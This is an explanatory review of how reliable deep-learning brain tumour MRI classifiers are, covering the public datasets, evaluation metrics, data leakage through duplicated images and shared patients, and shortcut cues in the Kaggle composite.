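# How reliable are deep-learning brain tumour classifiers on MRI? Dataset bias, preprocessing and uncertainty in ambiguous cases

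## What does a brain tumour MRI classifier do, and what is it tested on?

A brain tumour MRI classifier is a computer program that assigns a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) image of the head to one diagnosis from a short, fixed list, usually glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. Nearly all recent classifiers are deep neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on thousands of labelled examples instead of writing diagnostic rules by hand. Researchers often report that such a network classifies more than 95% of test images correctly. Most researchers train and test their networks on the same few public image collections, so the meaning of that percentage depends heavily on what those collections contain.

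### MRI and the four diagnoses

An MRI scanner puts the head in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and records the faint signal that comes back from hydrogen in the tissue. Each set of pulse timings, called a sequence, makes different tissues bright. For a T1-weighted image with contrast, staff first inject a gadolinium compound, which leaks out of the blood where a tumour has damaged the barrier between blood and brain and makes that part of the tumour bright. T2-weighted images make water bright, so they show swelling as well as the normal fluid in and around the brain. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) resembles T2 but darkens the free fluid, so the swelling stands out. Asare (2026) notes in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* that T2 and FLAIR also show a tumour's infiltrating margins and any parts that don't take up contrast. A radiologist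 with only the T1 image with contrast could underestimate how far a glioma extends.

Each MRI sequence produces a stack of parallel images called slices. In the oldest of the public collections, the slices are 6 mm thick with 1 mm between them, so a tumour three centimetres across appears in four or five. A radiologist scrolls through the whole stack, in several sequences, and can follow a doubtful bright spot through neighbouring slices to see whether it is only a blood vessel. The usual classifier receives only one slice. The public BraTS collection, used in a yearly competition in outlining tumours, is richer and supplies four aligned sequences (T1 with and without contrast, T2 and FLAIR), according to *A Review of U-Net Based Deep Learning Frameworks* (2026). But work on the four-class task has mostly used individual slices in JPEG format.

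Gliomas grow from the glial cells that support neurons, and they tend to infiltrate the surrounding brain. They include glioblastoma, which has a median survival of about 15 months even with surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Meningiomas grow from the membranes around the brain; most are benign and do harm by pressing on nearby tissue. Pituitary tumours grow in the hormone gland at the base of the brain, where they can upset hormone levels and press on the crossing of the optic nerves. Position therefore helps a good deal in telling the types apart. *Content-Based Image Retrieval Using Spatial Layout Information* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2014) notes that meningiomas usually lie near the skull and pituitary tumours beside the sphenoidal sinus, while gliomas are patchy and often have swelling around them. It also shows some difficult cases: two gliomas that look nothing alike, and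 a meningioma and a pituitary tumour that look much the same.

Pathologists need tissue to determine what a tumour is. The World Health Organization's 2021 classification of central nervous system tumours combines how the cells look under a microscope with molecular tests. It divides the common diffuse gliomas of adults into three types according to whether the tumour has a mutation in an IDH gene and whether it has lost chromosome arms 1p and 19q. A tumour without the IDH mutation can count as glioblastoma on molecular grounds even if its cells look less aggressive. An MRI slice shows none of these markers directly. The label "glioma" is much less specific than the diagnosis an oncologist uses to plan treatment, and even a classifier with a perfect score on the four-class task does not distinguish an oligodendroglioma from a glioblastoma.

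A radiologist's job is also broader than the four-class task. *A web modular AI interface for brain tumor MRI classification* (Hamalaya, Fayad and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. A radiologist decides whether a lesion is present, what it might be, where its edges are and whether it has grown, and may then ask for more imaging or a biopsy before a team plans treatment. The paper cites a study in which neuroradiologists spent about 11 to 18 minutes on each brain MRI. The radiologist must also consider metastases from cancers elsewhere, lymphoma, abscesses and inflammation, none of which is among the four classes. Some public datasets are broader. *TumorXAI* (2026) uses a 17-class Kaggle collection that includes 470 images of schwannoma, 542 of neurocytoma and 257 of other lesions. A four-class classifier has to assign a schwannoma to one of its four classes. In a balanced four-class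 test set, three in four images show a tumour, a proportion found in hardly any group of people who come for a head scan.

### From a slice to a confidence

Software first shrinks a greyscale slice of, say, 512 × 512 pixels to the size the network accepts, commonly 224 × 224, which leaves about a fifth as many pixels. It then normalises the brightness values, typically by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. In most of the networks that Asare tested, these constants come from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, because the networks learned general visual patterns from photographs before they were trained on brain scans. These networks take the three colour channels of a photograph as input, so the software fills all three with copies of the MRI slice's single grey channel.

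A convolutional neural network slides small grids of weights, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each grid produces a map of where one pattern occurs, and later layers combine these maps to detect larger patterns, progressing from edges to textures to shapes. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (Mbonu, Belonwu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision transformer, which instead cuts the slice into 196 square patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve successive blocks then update every list with a weighted mixture of all the others, so distant parts of the head can influence one another from the first block. An extra list, which belongs to no patch, gathers the information used to classify the slice.

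Either kind of network ends with four raw scores, called logits, one per class. Each can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four results.

| Class | Raw score | *e* to that power | Probability | Probability if every score doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
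| Glioma | 2.0 | 7.39 | 64.4% | 86.5% |
| Meningioma | 1.0 | 2.72 | 23.7% | 11.7% |
| Pituitary tumour | 0.0 | 1.00 | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| No tumour | −1.0 | 0.37 | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The program answers "glioma", the class with the highest probability, with a confidence of 64.4%. A network whose raw scores were all twice as large would give the same answer with a confidence of 86.5%. Both networks would have the same accuracy, so researchers have to check separately whether the stated probabilities match how often the classifier is right. The four probabilities also add up to 100% for any image. Softmax compares the four classes only with each other and has no way to express "none of these", so a metastasis or even an unrelated photograph also gets four percentages. The winning class doesn't need a majority, since any probability above 25% can be enough.

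Training sets the weights. For each of thousands of labelled slices, the training program computes a penalty that grows as the probability of the labelled class shrinks, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty. The classifier can therefore learn any regular difference between the classes in the training images, including one that lies outside the tumour or has no medical meaning.

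### Counting right and wrong answers

The standard way to present a classifier's results is a confusion matrix, with the true classes down the side and the predicted classes across the top. *Enhanced Performance of Brain Tumor Classification via Tumor Region Augmentation and Partition* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2015) contains a convenient example, from the group behind the first of the public collections. Their program was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier than a deep network, and it worked on small image patches from in and around a tumour outline that radiologists had drawn by hand. Its three classes were all types of tumour.

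| True class | Answer: meningioma | Answer: glioma | Answer: pituitary tumour | Total slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 571 | 57 | 80 | 708 |
| Glioma | 44 | 1,326 | 56 | 1,426 |
| Pituitary tumour | 75 | 54 | 801 | 930 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of slices in a class that the program recognises. It is 80.6% for meningioma (571 out of 708), 93.0% for glioma and 86.1% for pituitary tumour. Specificity is the share of slices outside a class that the program correctly keeps out of it. The program wrongly labelled 119 of the 2,356 slices without a meningioma as meningioma, so its specificity for that class is 94.9%.

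Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 2,698 out of 3,064, or 88.1%. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the class sensitivities, here 86.6%. Accuracy is slightly higher because gliomas make up almost half of the slices and are the class the program identifies best. A program that always answered "glioma" would reach 46.5% accuracy but only 33.3% balanced accuracy, the same as guessing at random among three classes.

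All these measures treat mistakes equally, however much harm they would do to the patient. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and CPU-Efficient Brain Tumor Classification from MRI*, report 90.62% accuracy on 1,600 images. Their network recognised 99% of the pituitary tumours but only 80.3% of the gliomas, and it labelled 30 of the 400 glioma images "no tumour". They rightly call this the most serious kind of error it made, but it can't be seen from the overall accuracy. The measures also count images rather than patients. Cheng and colleagues had 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, so a patient with sixteen slices counts sixteen times as much as a patient with one.

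### Where the public images come from

Those 3,064 slices are called the Figshare set, after the website where Cheng (2015) posted them as *brain tumor dataset*. Two Chinese hospitals, Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou and the General Hospital of Tianjin Medical University, made the scans between 2005 and 2010. All the slices are T1-weighted with contrast, and they include transverse, coronal and sagittal views.

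| Class | Patients | Slices |
|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 82 | 708 |
| Glioma | 89 | 1,426 |
| Pituitary tumour | 62 | 930 |

This collection is well documented compared with those that followed. Huang and colleagues, who used the same images, report that three radiologists took each patient's tumour type from the pathology report, labelled the images independently and then agreed on a label for each. The labels are therefore based on tissue, but the pathology reports were written a decade or more before the 2021 classification. The files include a patient identifier and a hand-drawn outline of the tumour.

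Huang and colleagues chose the slice in which the tumour looked largest, plus one to ten neighbouring slices. This suited their goal of searching a database for similar tumours. When the set is used to test a diagnostic program, the selection is itself a source of bias, because it leaves out the hard part of many real scans, the slices where a tumour is small, faint or only just in view. The set also contains no healthy brains, so anyone who wants a "no tumour" class has to get those images elsewhere.

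Two collections on Kaggle, a website for sharing data and running machine-learning contests, filled that gap. Bhuvaji, Kadam and colleagues (2020) published the first, SARTAJ, under the title *Brain Tumor Classification (MRI)*. It has four classes and 3,264 images, according to *NeuroTrustNet* (2026): 926 gliomas, 937 meningiomas, 901 pituitary tumours and 500 without a tumour. The second, Br35H, has two classes, with 1,500 images showing a tumour and 1,500 without one, according to *LHW-Net* (2026).

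In 2021 Masoud Nickparvar combined images from all three datasets into the Kaggle composite, which is now the usual benchmark for the four-class task. The curator's notes, preserved in Chaki's repost, *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset*, list Br35H as the source of the no-tumour images. According to the notes, the curator replaced the SARTAJ glioma images with Figshare ones because other people's results and the behaviour of models the curator had trained suggested that the SARTAJ labels were unreliable. The notes don't mention any review by a radiologist.

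The notes do not fully account for the no-tumour images. The first release has 2,000, but Br35H has only 1,500. The other 500 probably came from SARTAJ, which has exactly that number. Attempts to trace the images also leave their origins unclear. Asare matched 1,620 no-tumour images in a later release to Br35H and 196 to SARTAJ. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, matched 1,365 of 1,800 to SARTAJ. Both results can hold only if the two collections overlap or the composite repeats images, and Duong and colleagues did find that SARTAJ also contains many Figshare slices. They also found that 76 test gliomas in the later release are pixel copies of images in SARTAJ's glioma folder, which the curator describes as replaced.

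Papers give three different sizes for the composite.

| Images | Training / test | No-tumour images | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,023 | 5,712 / 1,311 | 2,000 | First release, the basis of most earlier studies |
| 7,200 | 5,600 / 1,600 | 1,800 | Version 2, released 13 February 2026, with 1,800 images in every class |
| 7,216 | 5,616 / 1,600 | 1,816 | The copy that Asare used in 2026 |

The first two are separate releases. Asare's copy matches the proportions of version 2 except for 16 extra no-tumour images in the training folder. It is unclear whether Kaggle served a slightly different release or the extra files were added by accident during copying. Papers throughout the literature confuse the two releases. For example, *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) gives the size as 7,023 images but the split as 5,600 and 1,600, which sum to 7,200.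 A citation does not show which release a paper used, because both share one permanent identifier, as Duong and colleagues note. The most reliable way to tell them apart is the size of the test folder, which holds 1,311 images in the first release and 1,600 in the second. Version 2 also includes 203 meningioma images whose file names mark them as altered copies of other images, such as rotations. The curator announced version 2 as free of duplicates, but the audit by Duong and colleagues contradicted this.

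The newest dataset derived from the composite is BRISC2025, which Fateh, Rezvani and colleagues (2026), in *BRISC*, made from its first release. They kept only T1-weighted images, had a radiologist and a physician check labels, removed duplicates and added tumour outlines. This left 6,000 images, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The labelling improved, but the cleaning was uneven. The pituitary class has 1,757 images, 1,457 for training and 300 for testing, the same as in the first release, so the cleaning seems to have removed nothing there. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* (2026) describes removing a further 50 byte-identical files before training. The "non-tumorous" class also combines healthy brains with abscesses and cysts, two groups that a radiologist would hardly treat as one finding. Because every image in BRISC2025 comes from the composite,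 good results on the two datasets are not independent.

### What the files do not record

The composite dataset includes Figshare's slices but not its patient identifiers or tumour outlines. Hamalaya and colleagues note that it also lacks the patients' age and sex, the tumours' grade, size and location, the make of scanner, the imaging protocol and the rule for choosing slices. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) adds that the scan dates, the labelling method and the labellers' qualifications are missing. For images that did not come from Figshare, users therefore cannot tell whether a "glioma" label is based on a pathologist's examination of tissue or on someone's judgement by eye.

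Without such records, even basic descriptions conflict. Hamalaya and colleagues call the composite a single-centre dataset, while Mbonu and colleagues write that the same 7,023 images come from multiple imaging centres. Das and colleagues describe version 2 as contrast-enhanced T1-weighted images, but Asare found several kinds of MRI contrast in it, and Fateh and colleagues had to remove T2-weighted images from the first release. Duong and colleagues found one "no tumour" image that appears to be a computed tomography slice rather than an MRI, and 13 images that the composite labels as pituitary tumours but the original Figshare files label as meningiomas.

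The missing patient identifiers are the most serious problem. Without them, a developer cannot tell which slices belong to the same person, and so cannot prevent that person's slices from appearing in both the training and test folders.

### The accuracy figures in question

Researchers report some very high accuracies on these images. In the abstract of *Advanced Brain Tumor Classification in MR Images*, Soylu (2025) reports 98.73% accuracy and an F1 score of 95.29% for Xception, a convolutional network, on the 7,023-image release. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of a class's positive answers that are correct). It is normally close to accuracy when classes are nearly equal in size, so a gap of more than three points is odd. Hamalaya and colleagues report 98% for another convolutional network, VGG19, on the release's own test folder, but warn that slices from one patient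 may be in both the training and test sets. Some recent figures are lower. Sankaran (2026) reports 93.20% on Kaggle images of the same four classes, and Das and colleagues report the 90.62% above.

Mbonu and colleagues report the highest of these accuracies, 99.29%. Instead of using the curator's split, they pooled all 7,023 images and randomly drew a tenth for testing. Their vision transformer classified 698 of the 703 test images correctly, and none of the five errors confused a tumour with a healthy brain. Even if the test images were independent, five errors would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 98.3% to 99.8%, a range that includes the 98.70% of the rival transformer they say they surpass. They report an advantage of 1.19 percentage points and about 120 fewer mistakes per 7,000 patients. However, the two accuracies in their table differ by 0.59 points, or about 41 mistakes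 per 7,000 images, not patients. There is no record of how many patients the 7,023 images came from.

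## Have the test images or patients already appeared in training?

Most images in the Kaggle composite's test folder have a copy in its training folder, and nearly all the test patients whom researchers could identify have other slices there. A test score estimates how a classifier will do on new patients only if the test patients are new to it. Three kinds of repetition can break that condition. An exact duplicate is the same picture stored twice. A near-duplicate is the same picture resized, recompressed, brightened or mirrored. Two slices of one patient are different pictures taken a few millimetres apart, but they show the same head on the same scanner, often with the same tumour.

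Having slices from one patient in both the training and test sets is a problem because a patient usually has one diagnosis. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026) reports that each of the 233 patient identifiers in the Figshare set goes with a single tumour type. A network that has learned to associate some detail of one patient's skull with the label "meningioma" can classify that patient's other slices correctly without having learned anything about meningiomas.

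Splitting slices at random makes it almost unavoidable that test patients also appear in training. Patients in the Figshare set have about 13 slices each. If a developer randomly picks a tenth of all slices for testing and trains on the rest, the chance that a test slice from a patient with 13 slices has none of the other 12 in training is about one in a trillion. Mbonu and colleagues obtained their 99.29% with this kind of split.

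Researchers call overlap between the training and test sets data leakage. Yagis and colleagues (2021) compared splitting brain MRI data by slice with splitting it by person, and showed that the two methods can give different estimates of performance. In 2026, several groups measured how much leakage the brain tumour collections contain and how much it raises the scores.

### How to find a copy

A file hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, turns the bytes of a file into a short fingerprint. Identical files have identical fingerprints, so a match practically proves that two files are the same. But the method misses many duplicate images, because changing a single byte gives a completely different fingerprint. Vangala and colleagues found no byte-identical files across the composite's two folders. Duong and colleagues hashed the decoded greyscale pixels instead of the stored bytes and found 114 test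 images that matched a training image pixel for pixel.

A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* describes a version in which software shrinks the image to 32 × 32 pixels, breaks it down into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keeps the 64 coarsest. It then records whether each is above or below the median, which gives a string of 64 ones and zeros. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ, and a small distance suggests a copy.

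Perceptual hashing flags far too many brain scans as copies. Heads sit in much the same position on a black background, so scans of unrelated people share most of their coarse patterns. Vangala and colleagues showed this using a control collection of children's chest X-rays, in which neither byte comparison nor pixel comparison found any overlap between training and test images. They applied a 64-bit difference hash, which records coarse changes in brightness, and counted images as copies if their hashes differed by up to five bits, a common setting. The hash flagged 93% of the X-ray test images, when it should have flagged none. It also flagged 63% of the composite's test images, but given the error on the X-rays, that figure can't be used to estimate how many are copies.

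Two other results support this. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* reports that 60% of test slices in one collection had a close hash match in training, even though the collection was split strictly by patient. Asare first tried to group the composite's images by hash alone. Matches linked the images in chains, with one resembling a second and the second resembling a third, so 1,500 training images fell into a single group and only 180 were left for validation.

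Normalised cross-correlation (NCC) compares the pixels themselves. Software shrinks both images to thumbnails, subtracts each thumbnail's mean brightness and calculates

NCC(a, b) = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of pixel *i* in the two thumbnails, and ā and b̄ are the means. The result is between −1 and 1. A row of four pixels is enough to show how the formula works.

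| Row | Pixel values | NCC with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1 |
| Brighter, with twice the contrast | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1 |
| Last two pixels swapped | 10, 20, 40, 30 | 0.8 |
| Mirrored | 40, 30, 20, 10 | −1 |

A search for reprocessed copies needs a score that changes in brightness and contrast don't affect, and this one meets that need, but mirroring an image changes its score a lot. Because a head is roughly symmetrical, its mirror image scores well above −1, but the score can still fall below the cut-off for a copy.

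Vangala and colleagues set that cut-off at 0.98, using 64 × 64-pixel thumbnails. In the composite, 460 test images met it and 432 still met a cut-off of 0.995, so the count changes little with a stricter threshold. None of the X-rays met the 0.98 cut-off. The median best match was similar for the X-rays (0.900) and the brain scans (0.919), but only the brain scans had a second cluster of matches close to 1.

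Both Asare, and Duong and colleagues, used a perceptual hash to shortlist pairs of images and then checked them with NCC, which rejected more than a third of the 8,922 pairs on Asare's shortlist. Duong and colleagues also inspected a sample by eye. All 130 accepted pairs in the sample showed the same image or another slice of the same examination. So did most of the 40 rejected pairs, so their method misses copies more often than it reports false ones.

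### How to recover the patients

Comparing images cannot reliably show that two different slices belong to one person. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* tested its perceptual hash on a separate dataset with known patients. At the chosen limit of six differing bits, 82% of the pairs the hash linked came from one patient, but it found only 5.8% of all same-patient pairs. Raising the limit to ten bits increased the share of same-patient pairs found to 14%, but most of the linked pairs then came from different patients.

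Researchers can recover some of the composite's missing patient identifiers by matching each image to its Figshare original and copying the identifier stored there. Vangala and colleagues did this with NCC. As a check, they found that none of the 400 no-tumour test images matched, as expected, because the Figshare set has no healthy brains. They also warn that the Figshare files store each image column by column, so software that reads them row by row finds no matches, and a careless auditor could report that no patients overlap.

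### How much of the test folder repeats the training folder

Three groups audited the 1,600-image test folder of the composite's version 2.

| Audit | Test images with a copy in training | Test images traced to Figshare | Traced images whose patient is also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vangala and colleagues | 460 (28.8%) | 201 | 192 (95.5%) |
| Asare | 569 (35.6%) | 305 | 296 (97.0%) |
| Duong and colleagues | 1,269 (79.3%) | 917 | 915 (99.8%) |

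Counts of copies differ mainly because of mirror images. Duong and colleagues first used a detector much like Asare's and found 757 test images with a copy. When they compared every pair in all eight orientations of a square (four rotations and their mirror images), the number rose to 1,269. The composite contains 1,755 Figshare slices between two and five times each, typically once as a mirrored greyscale file and once as an unmirrored colour file. Duplication is worse in the no-tumour class, where all 400 test images have a copy in training and one group consists of 83 processed copies of a single axial slice.

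A mirrored copy of a training image is still a problem in the test set, because training programs commonly flip images at random to add variety. A network trained this way has in effect trained on the mirror image too. Vangala and colleagues and Asare both trained their networks with random flips.

Mirroring probably also explains why the first two audits traced so few images to Figshare. The share of traced images whose patient also appears in training hardly changes as more images are traced, so the 95.5% was not due to a small sample. Of the 233 Figshare patients, 209 have images in both the training and test folders. Duong and colleagues were left with only 87 test images that had neither a detected copy nor a known patient in training: 74 gliomas, 11 meningiomas and two pituitary tumours.

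The copies also expose labelling errors. Asare found ten pairs of near-duplicates with different diagnoses, so at least one label in each pair must be wrong. A network that has memorised one of those labels will gain or lose a mark for reasons unrelated to medicine.

### What happens when networks train without the overlap

Three of the 2026 studies directly measured how much copied images affect the score. They trained the same network twice, once with the overlap between training and test data and once without it, and compared the results. Counting the copies does not show this effect.

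Li and Oluwadare divided the 3,064 slices in the original Figshare set into five parts, called folds, in two ways. The first kept all of a patient's slices in the same fold. The second assigned slices individually, spreading each class evenly across the folds, so 224 of the 233 patients had slices in more than one fold. Under each scheme, they trained four convolutional networks on four folds and tested them on the fifth, rotating the folds until each network had made one prediction for every slice. The table gives balanced accuracy.

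| Network | Patients kept apart | Slices dealt out individually | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 (2.4 to 6.7) |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 (2.8 to 6.9) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.3) |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.3) |

A four-point drop from a score of 98% greatly increases the number of mistakes. ResNet50 misclassified 164 slices when no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, and 45 when slices were assigned individually, so the usual kind of split hid nearly three quarters of its errors. When Li and Oluwadare repeated the experiment for two of the networks with new random splits and new starting points for training, the gap stayed between 3.1 and 4.7 points.

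The extra accuracy came from a split that allowed different slices from the same patients to appear in both the training and test sets. Duplicate images can't explain this gap, because Li and Oluwadare found no exact duplicates in the Figshare set, and no pair of slices they examined from different patients reached a normalised cross-correlation (NCC) of 0.95.

It is harder to say whether the networks recognise the person. Li and Oluwadare held the test slices fixed and changed only the training set, adding either other slices from the test patients or, as a control, equally many slices of the same tumour types from other patients. When the training set included other slices from all eligible test patients, ResNet50 gained 5.9 points over the control in one fold and 0.2 in another, and DenseNet121 gained 4.5 and 1.9. Only the 5.9-point gain remained significant after correction for multiple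 tests, and the gain didn't grow steadily as slices from more test patients were added. Each fold has fewer than 50 patients, so a few difficult patients may determine the result. Two slices of one patient also share a scanner and a tumour position, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the patient's identity.

Some patient identifiers differ only in a final letter and might belong to the same person, although the dataset's author advised Li and Oluwadare to treat them as different people. When Li and Oluwadare excluded the 734 slices whose patients might therefore appear in two folds, the gap for ResNet50 was 5.0 points, so this uncertainty doesn't undermine the main result.

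*Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* isolates the effect of near-duplicates instead, using BRISC2025, the curated dataset derived from the composite. The researchers used their perceptual hash to find training images close to a test image with the same label and viewing plane. They then built two versions of each training fold, with the same total number of images and the same number from each tumour class and plane. One version excluded the near-duplicates. In the other, near-duplicates of test images replaced unrelated images and made up about 1,140 of some 3,000. MedNeXt-B, trained five times on each version with different random starting points, averaged 96.5% on the 995 test images without the near-duplicates and 99.1% with them, a difference of 2.6 points (95% interval 2.1 to 3.2). Sensitivity for meningioma rose by 7.5 points, about as much as ResNet50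 gained for meningioma in Li and Oluwadare's experiment.

The 2.6-point estimate does not apply directly to other studies. Near-duplicates made up about 38% of the altered training folds, compared with 24% of the training data as BRISC2025 supplies it, which pushes the estimate up. The supposedly clean folds must also have contained many slices from test patients, given how few such pairs the hash can find, which pushes the estimate down. There's no way to tell which effect is larger.

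Duong and colleagues ran the most informative test on the composite. In an earlier version of their paper, they kept together only the copies that their original detector found. They later regrouped the images by Figshare patient and by copies in any orientation, then retrained the same networks with the same settings. Scores for networks fully fine-tuned from ImageNet weights fell by 3.3 to 3.6 points, to between 94.1% and 94.5%. Scores for simple classifiers on top of frozen ImageNet networks fell by 3.3 to 7.8 points.

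They also found that the fully adjusted networks lost 3.7 to 4.0 points of accuracy on images that had previously had a copy in training, and 3.5 to 4.6 points on images that had shared only a patient with the training set. On the 750 images with no known link to training, the change ranged from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 1.2, and was never distinguishable from zero. If the new division had been harder, or had left the networks with less useful training data, accuracy on these unlinked images should have fallen too. This makes the comparison the best evidence that overlap raises scores on the composite. It may understate the full effect, because the earlier division had already kept some copies apart.

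The three experiments agree fairly well, but they are not independent because Figshare slices make up all or much of the data in each. They suggest that a network with a published accuracy of 98% on these collections would be about 94% or 95% accurate on new patients from the same sources.

### Why deleting test images gives a different answer

Retraining takes time, so auditors often train a network once, delete the overlapping images from the test set and score the network again on the rest. Vangala and colleagues did this with nine networks, each trained three times on the composite's training folder. Deleting the 460 near-duplicates left 1,140 test images, and average balanced accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Three weak networks account for nearly all of that rise. One of them, a small network designed by hand, went from 58.9% to 62.2%. The six networks that scored above 92% changed by 0.3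 points or less.

Vangala and colleagues warn against concluding that the copies did no harm. Deleting images from the test set doesn't change the network, and what it learned from the copies and from the test patients' other slices still helps it classify the remaining test images. Duong and colleagues counted 1,269 images in this folder that have a copy in training. At least 809 of the 1,140 remaining images therefore had one too, so the experiment mostly compared repeated images with other repeated images.

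The near-duplicates might also have been unusually hard or easy to classify, which would hide any effect of memorisation. Vangala and colleagues tried to rule this out with two networks that had never trained on these collections and so could not have memorised them. BiomedCLIP, trained on medical images and text, was 3.5 points more accurate on the near-duplicates than on the remaining images. CLIP, a general-purpose equivalent, was 10.1 points less accurate on them. Because the two controls contradicted each other, the researchers reported that the attempt had failed.

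Asare used the same design and got a very different result. He removed test images that had a detected copy in the training folder or came from a patient known to appear there, leaving 773 he considered clean. On these, the six main networks scored 90.3% to 91.7%, which is 3.5 to 4.2 points below their scores on all 1,600 test images. The results for one of them, EfficientNetV2-M, show how lopsided the errors were.

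| Part of the test folder | Images | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,600 | about 71 | 95.6% |
| Clean images | 773 | about 67 | 91.3% |
| Images with a detected copy or shared patient | 827 | about 4 | 99.5% |

The network was almost perfect on material that had appeared in training and made nearly all its mistakes on the rest. This suggests that repetition inflated its score, but the clean images also differ from the others in ways unrelated to repetition. Asare traced 305 test images to Figshare, and 296 of them shared a patient with the training folder. The clean subset can therefore contain at most nine Figshare images, which his networks classified accurately.

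The mix of diagnoses probably changes too. When Duong and colleagues first drew a clean subset from this folder with a similar detector, 352 of its 832 images (42%) were gliomas, compared with 25% in the whole folder, and only 26 showed no tumour. EfficientNetV2-M correctly classified 84.3% of gliomas and at least 98.5% of every other class. At those rates, its accuracy on a set with the subset's class mix would be 92.9%. If Asare's clean subset has a similar mix, much of the fall in accuracy comes from its larger share of gliomas.

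The 76 test gliomas from SARTAJ have doubtful labels, and the training folder has no gliomas from that source. Almost all of them count as clean because no training image resembles them. When Duong and colleagues trained networks on the official training folder, the networks misclassified 55 to 61 of the 87 test images with no known link to a training image, and most of those 87 are SARTAJ gliomas. In Asare's experiment, 63 of EfficientNetV2-M's 71 errors were on gliomas, so gliomas account for at least 59 of its 67 errors on the clean images. Many of these are probably the same SARTAJ images. For those, unfamiliar sources and wrong labels explain the errors as plausibly as the absence of a memorised training copy.

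Asare's own validation results support this reading. He had set aside 1,093 images from the training folder for validation, with no detected copies and no known patients in common with the images used to fit the networks. The main networks got 98.4% to 99.4% of them right. Keeping detected copies and known patients apart did not by itself bring accuracy down to 91%. (Mirrored copies may have slipped through here as well. They certainly did in the clean test subset: at least 686 of its 773 images have a copy or a patient in the training folder by the stricter audit of Duong and colleagues.)

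The drop of about four points that Asare found is similar to the results of the retraining studies, but it measures something else, and the similarity is probably largely a coincidence. Duong and colleagues made the opposite mistake with the same kind of comparison. In their first version, they compared overlapping test images with clean ones and estimated the effect of leakage at less than half a point. After retraining, they wrote that this estimate had been wrong.

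### Attempts at a clean dataset

Several groups have tried to solve the problem by publishing cleaner data. Version 2 of the composite did not succeed. BRISC2025 did better, but *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* still linked 1,174 of the dataset's 4,955 distinct training images to the test set. BRISC2025 also lacks the patient identifiers needed to separate training and test data by patient.

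Dimock's *New AI model for brain tumor detection tackles a hidden data problem* describes a third dataset, built by a group at Northeastern University's Khoury College, as free of leakage. The researchers used file fingerprints and image similarity to reduce the public collections to 3,522 unique images, on which their MTA-Swin network reached 98.5%. Neither method can group different slices from the same patient. Splitting the Figshare set by slice added three to five points even though it had no duplicates, so a high score on unique images does not show that the test patients were new.

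Vangala and colleagues published their list of copies and a test folder without them, but say they don't consider the folder a repaired benchmark. Duong and colleagues have made the most thorough division of the composite so far. They sorted its images into 754 groups so that no known patient's images and no detected copies are split between training and test. They could identify patients for 4,846 of the 5,400 tumour images and for none of the 1,800 images without a tumour. Among the unidentified images, two slices from the same person can still be split between training and test if they don't look alike.

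Developers who only need to tell three kinds of tumour apart have a simpler option, because the Figshare set comes divided into five folds. Li and Oluwadare found that none of its 233 patient identifiers appears in more than one fold, so they can use these folds to report a patient-disjoint result without further investigation.

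## Can the diagnosis be predicted without seeing the tumour?

The diagnosis can largely be predicted without seeing the tumour. A program given only file properties, such as file size and pixel dimensions, separates the Kaggle composite's tumour images from its no-tumour images with 95.9% balanced accuracy. Networks given Figshare slices with the tumour blanked out still reach about 80% to 93% in naming the tumour type. Keeping copies of training images and patients used in training out of the test set doesn't prevent this, because the cues come from how people assembled the collections, and a new patient from the same source brings the same cues. It is harder to establish whether ordinary classifiers rely on these cues when the tumour is visible.

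A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but is not evidence of the disease. If the no-tumour images were slightly sharper than the others, a network could learn to classify images by sharpness. It would then do well on test images from the same collections but fail at a hospital where all patients are scanned on the same machine.

### How the source gives away the class

The composite has a shortcut of this kind, called source confounding, in which the collection an image came from predicts its diagnosis. Most of the tumour images come from Figshare, and the curator says the no-tumour images come from Br35H. Asare checked this by assigning every image to whichever of the three original collections contained the image with the closest perceptual hash. The total matches across his training, validation and test images are as follows.

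| Class | Figshare | SARTAJ | Br35H | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 580 | 132 | 59 | 1,029 | 1,800 |
| Meningioma | 794 | 259 | 109 | 638 | 1,800 |
| Pituitary tumour | 746 | 217 | 15 | 822 | 1,800 |
| No tumour | 0 | 196 | 1,620 | 0 | 1,816 |

Most of the tumour images without a match are probably Figshare slices that the composite stores as mirror images, which the hash doesn't recognise.

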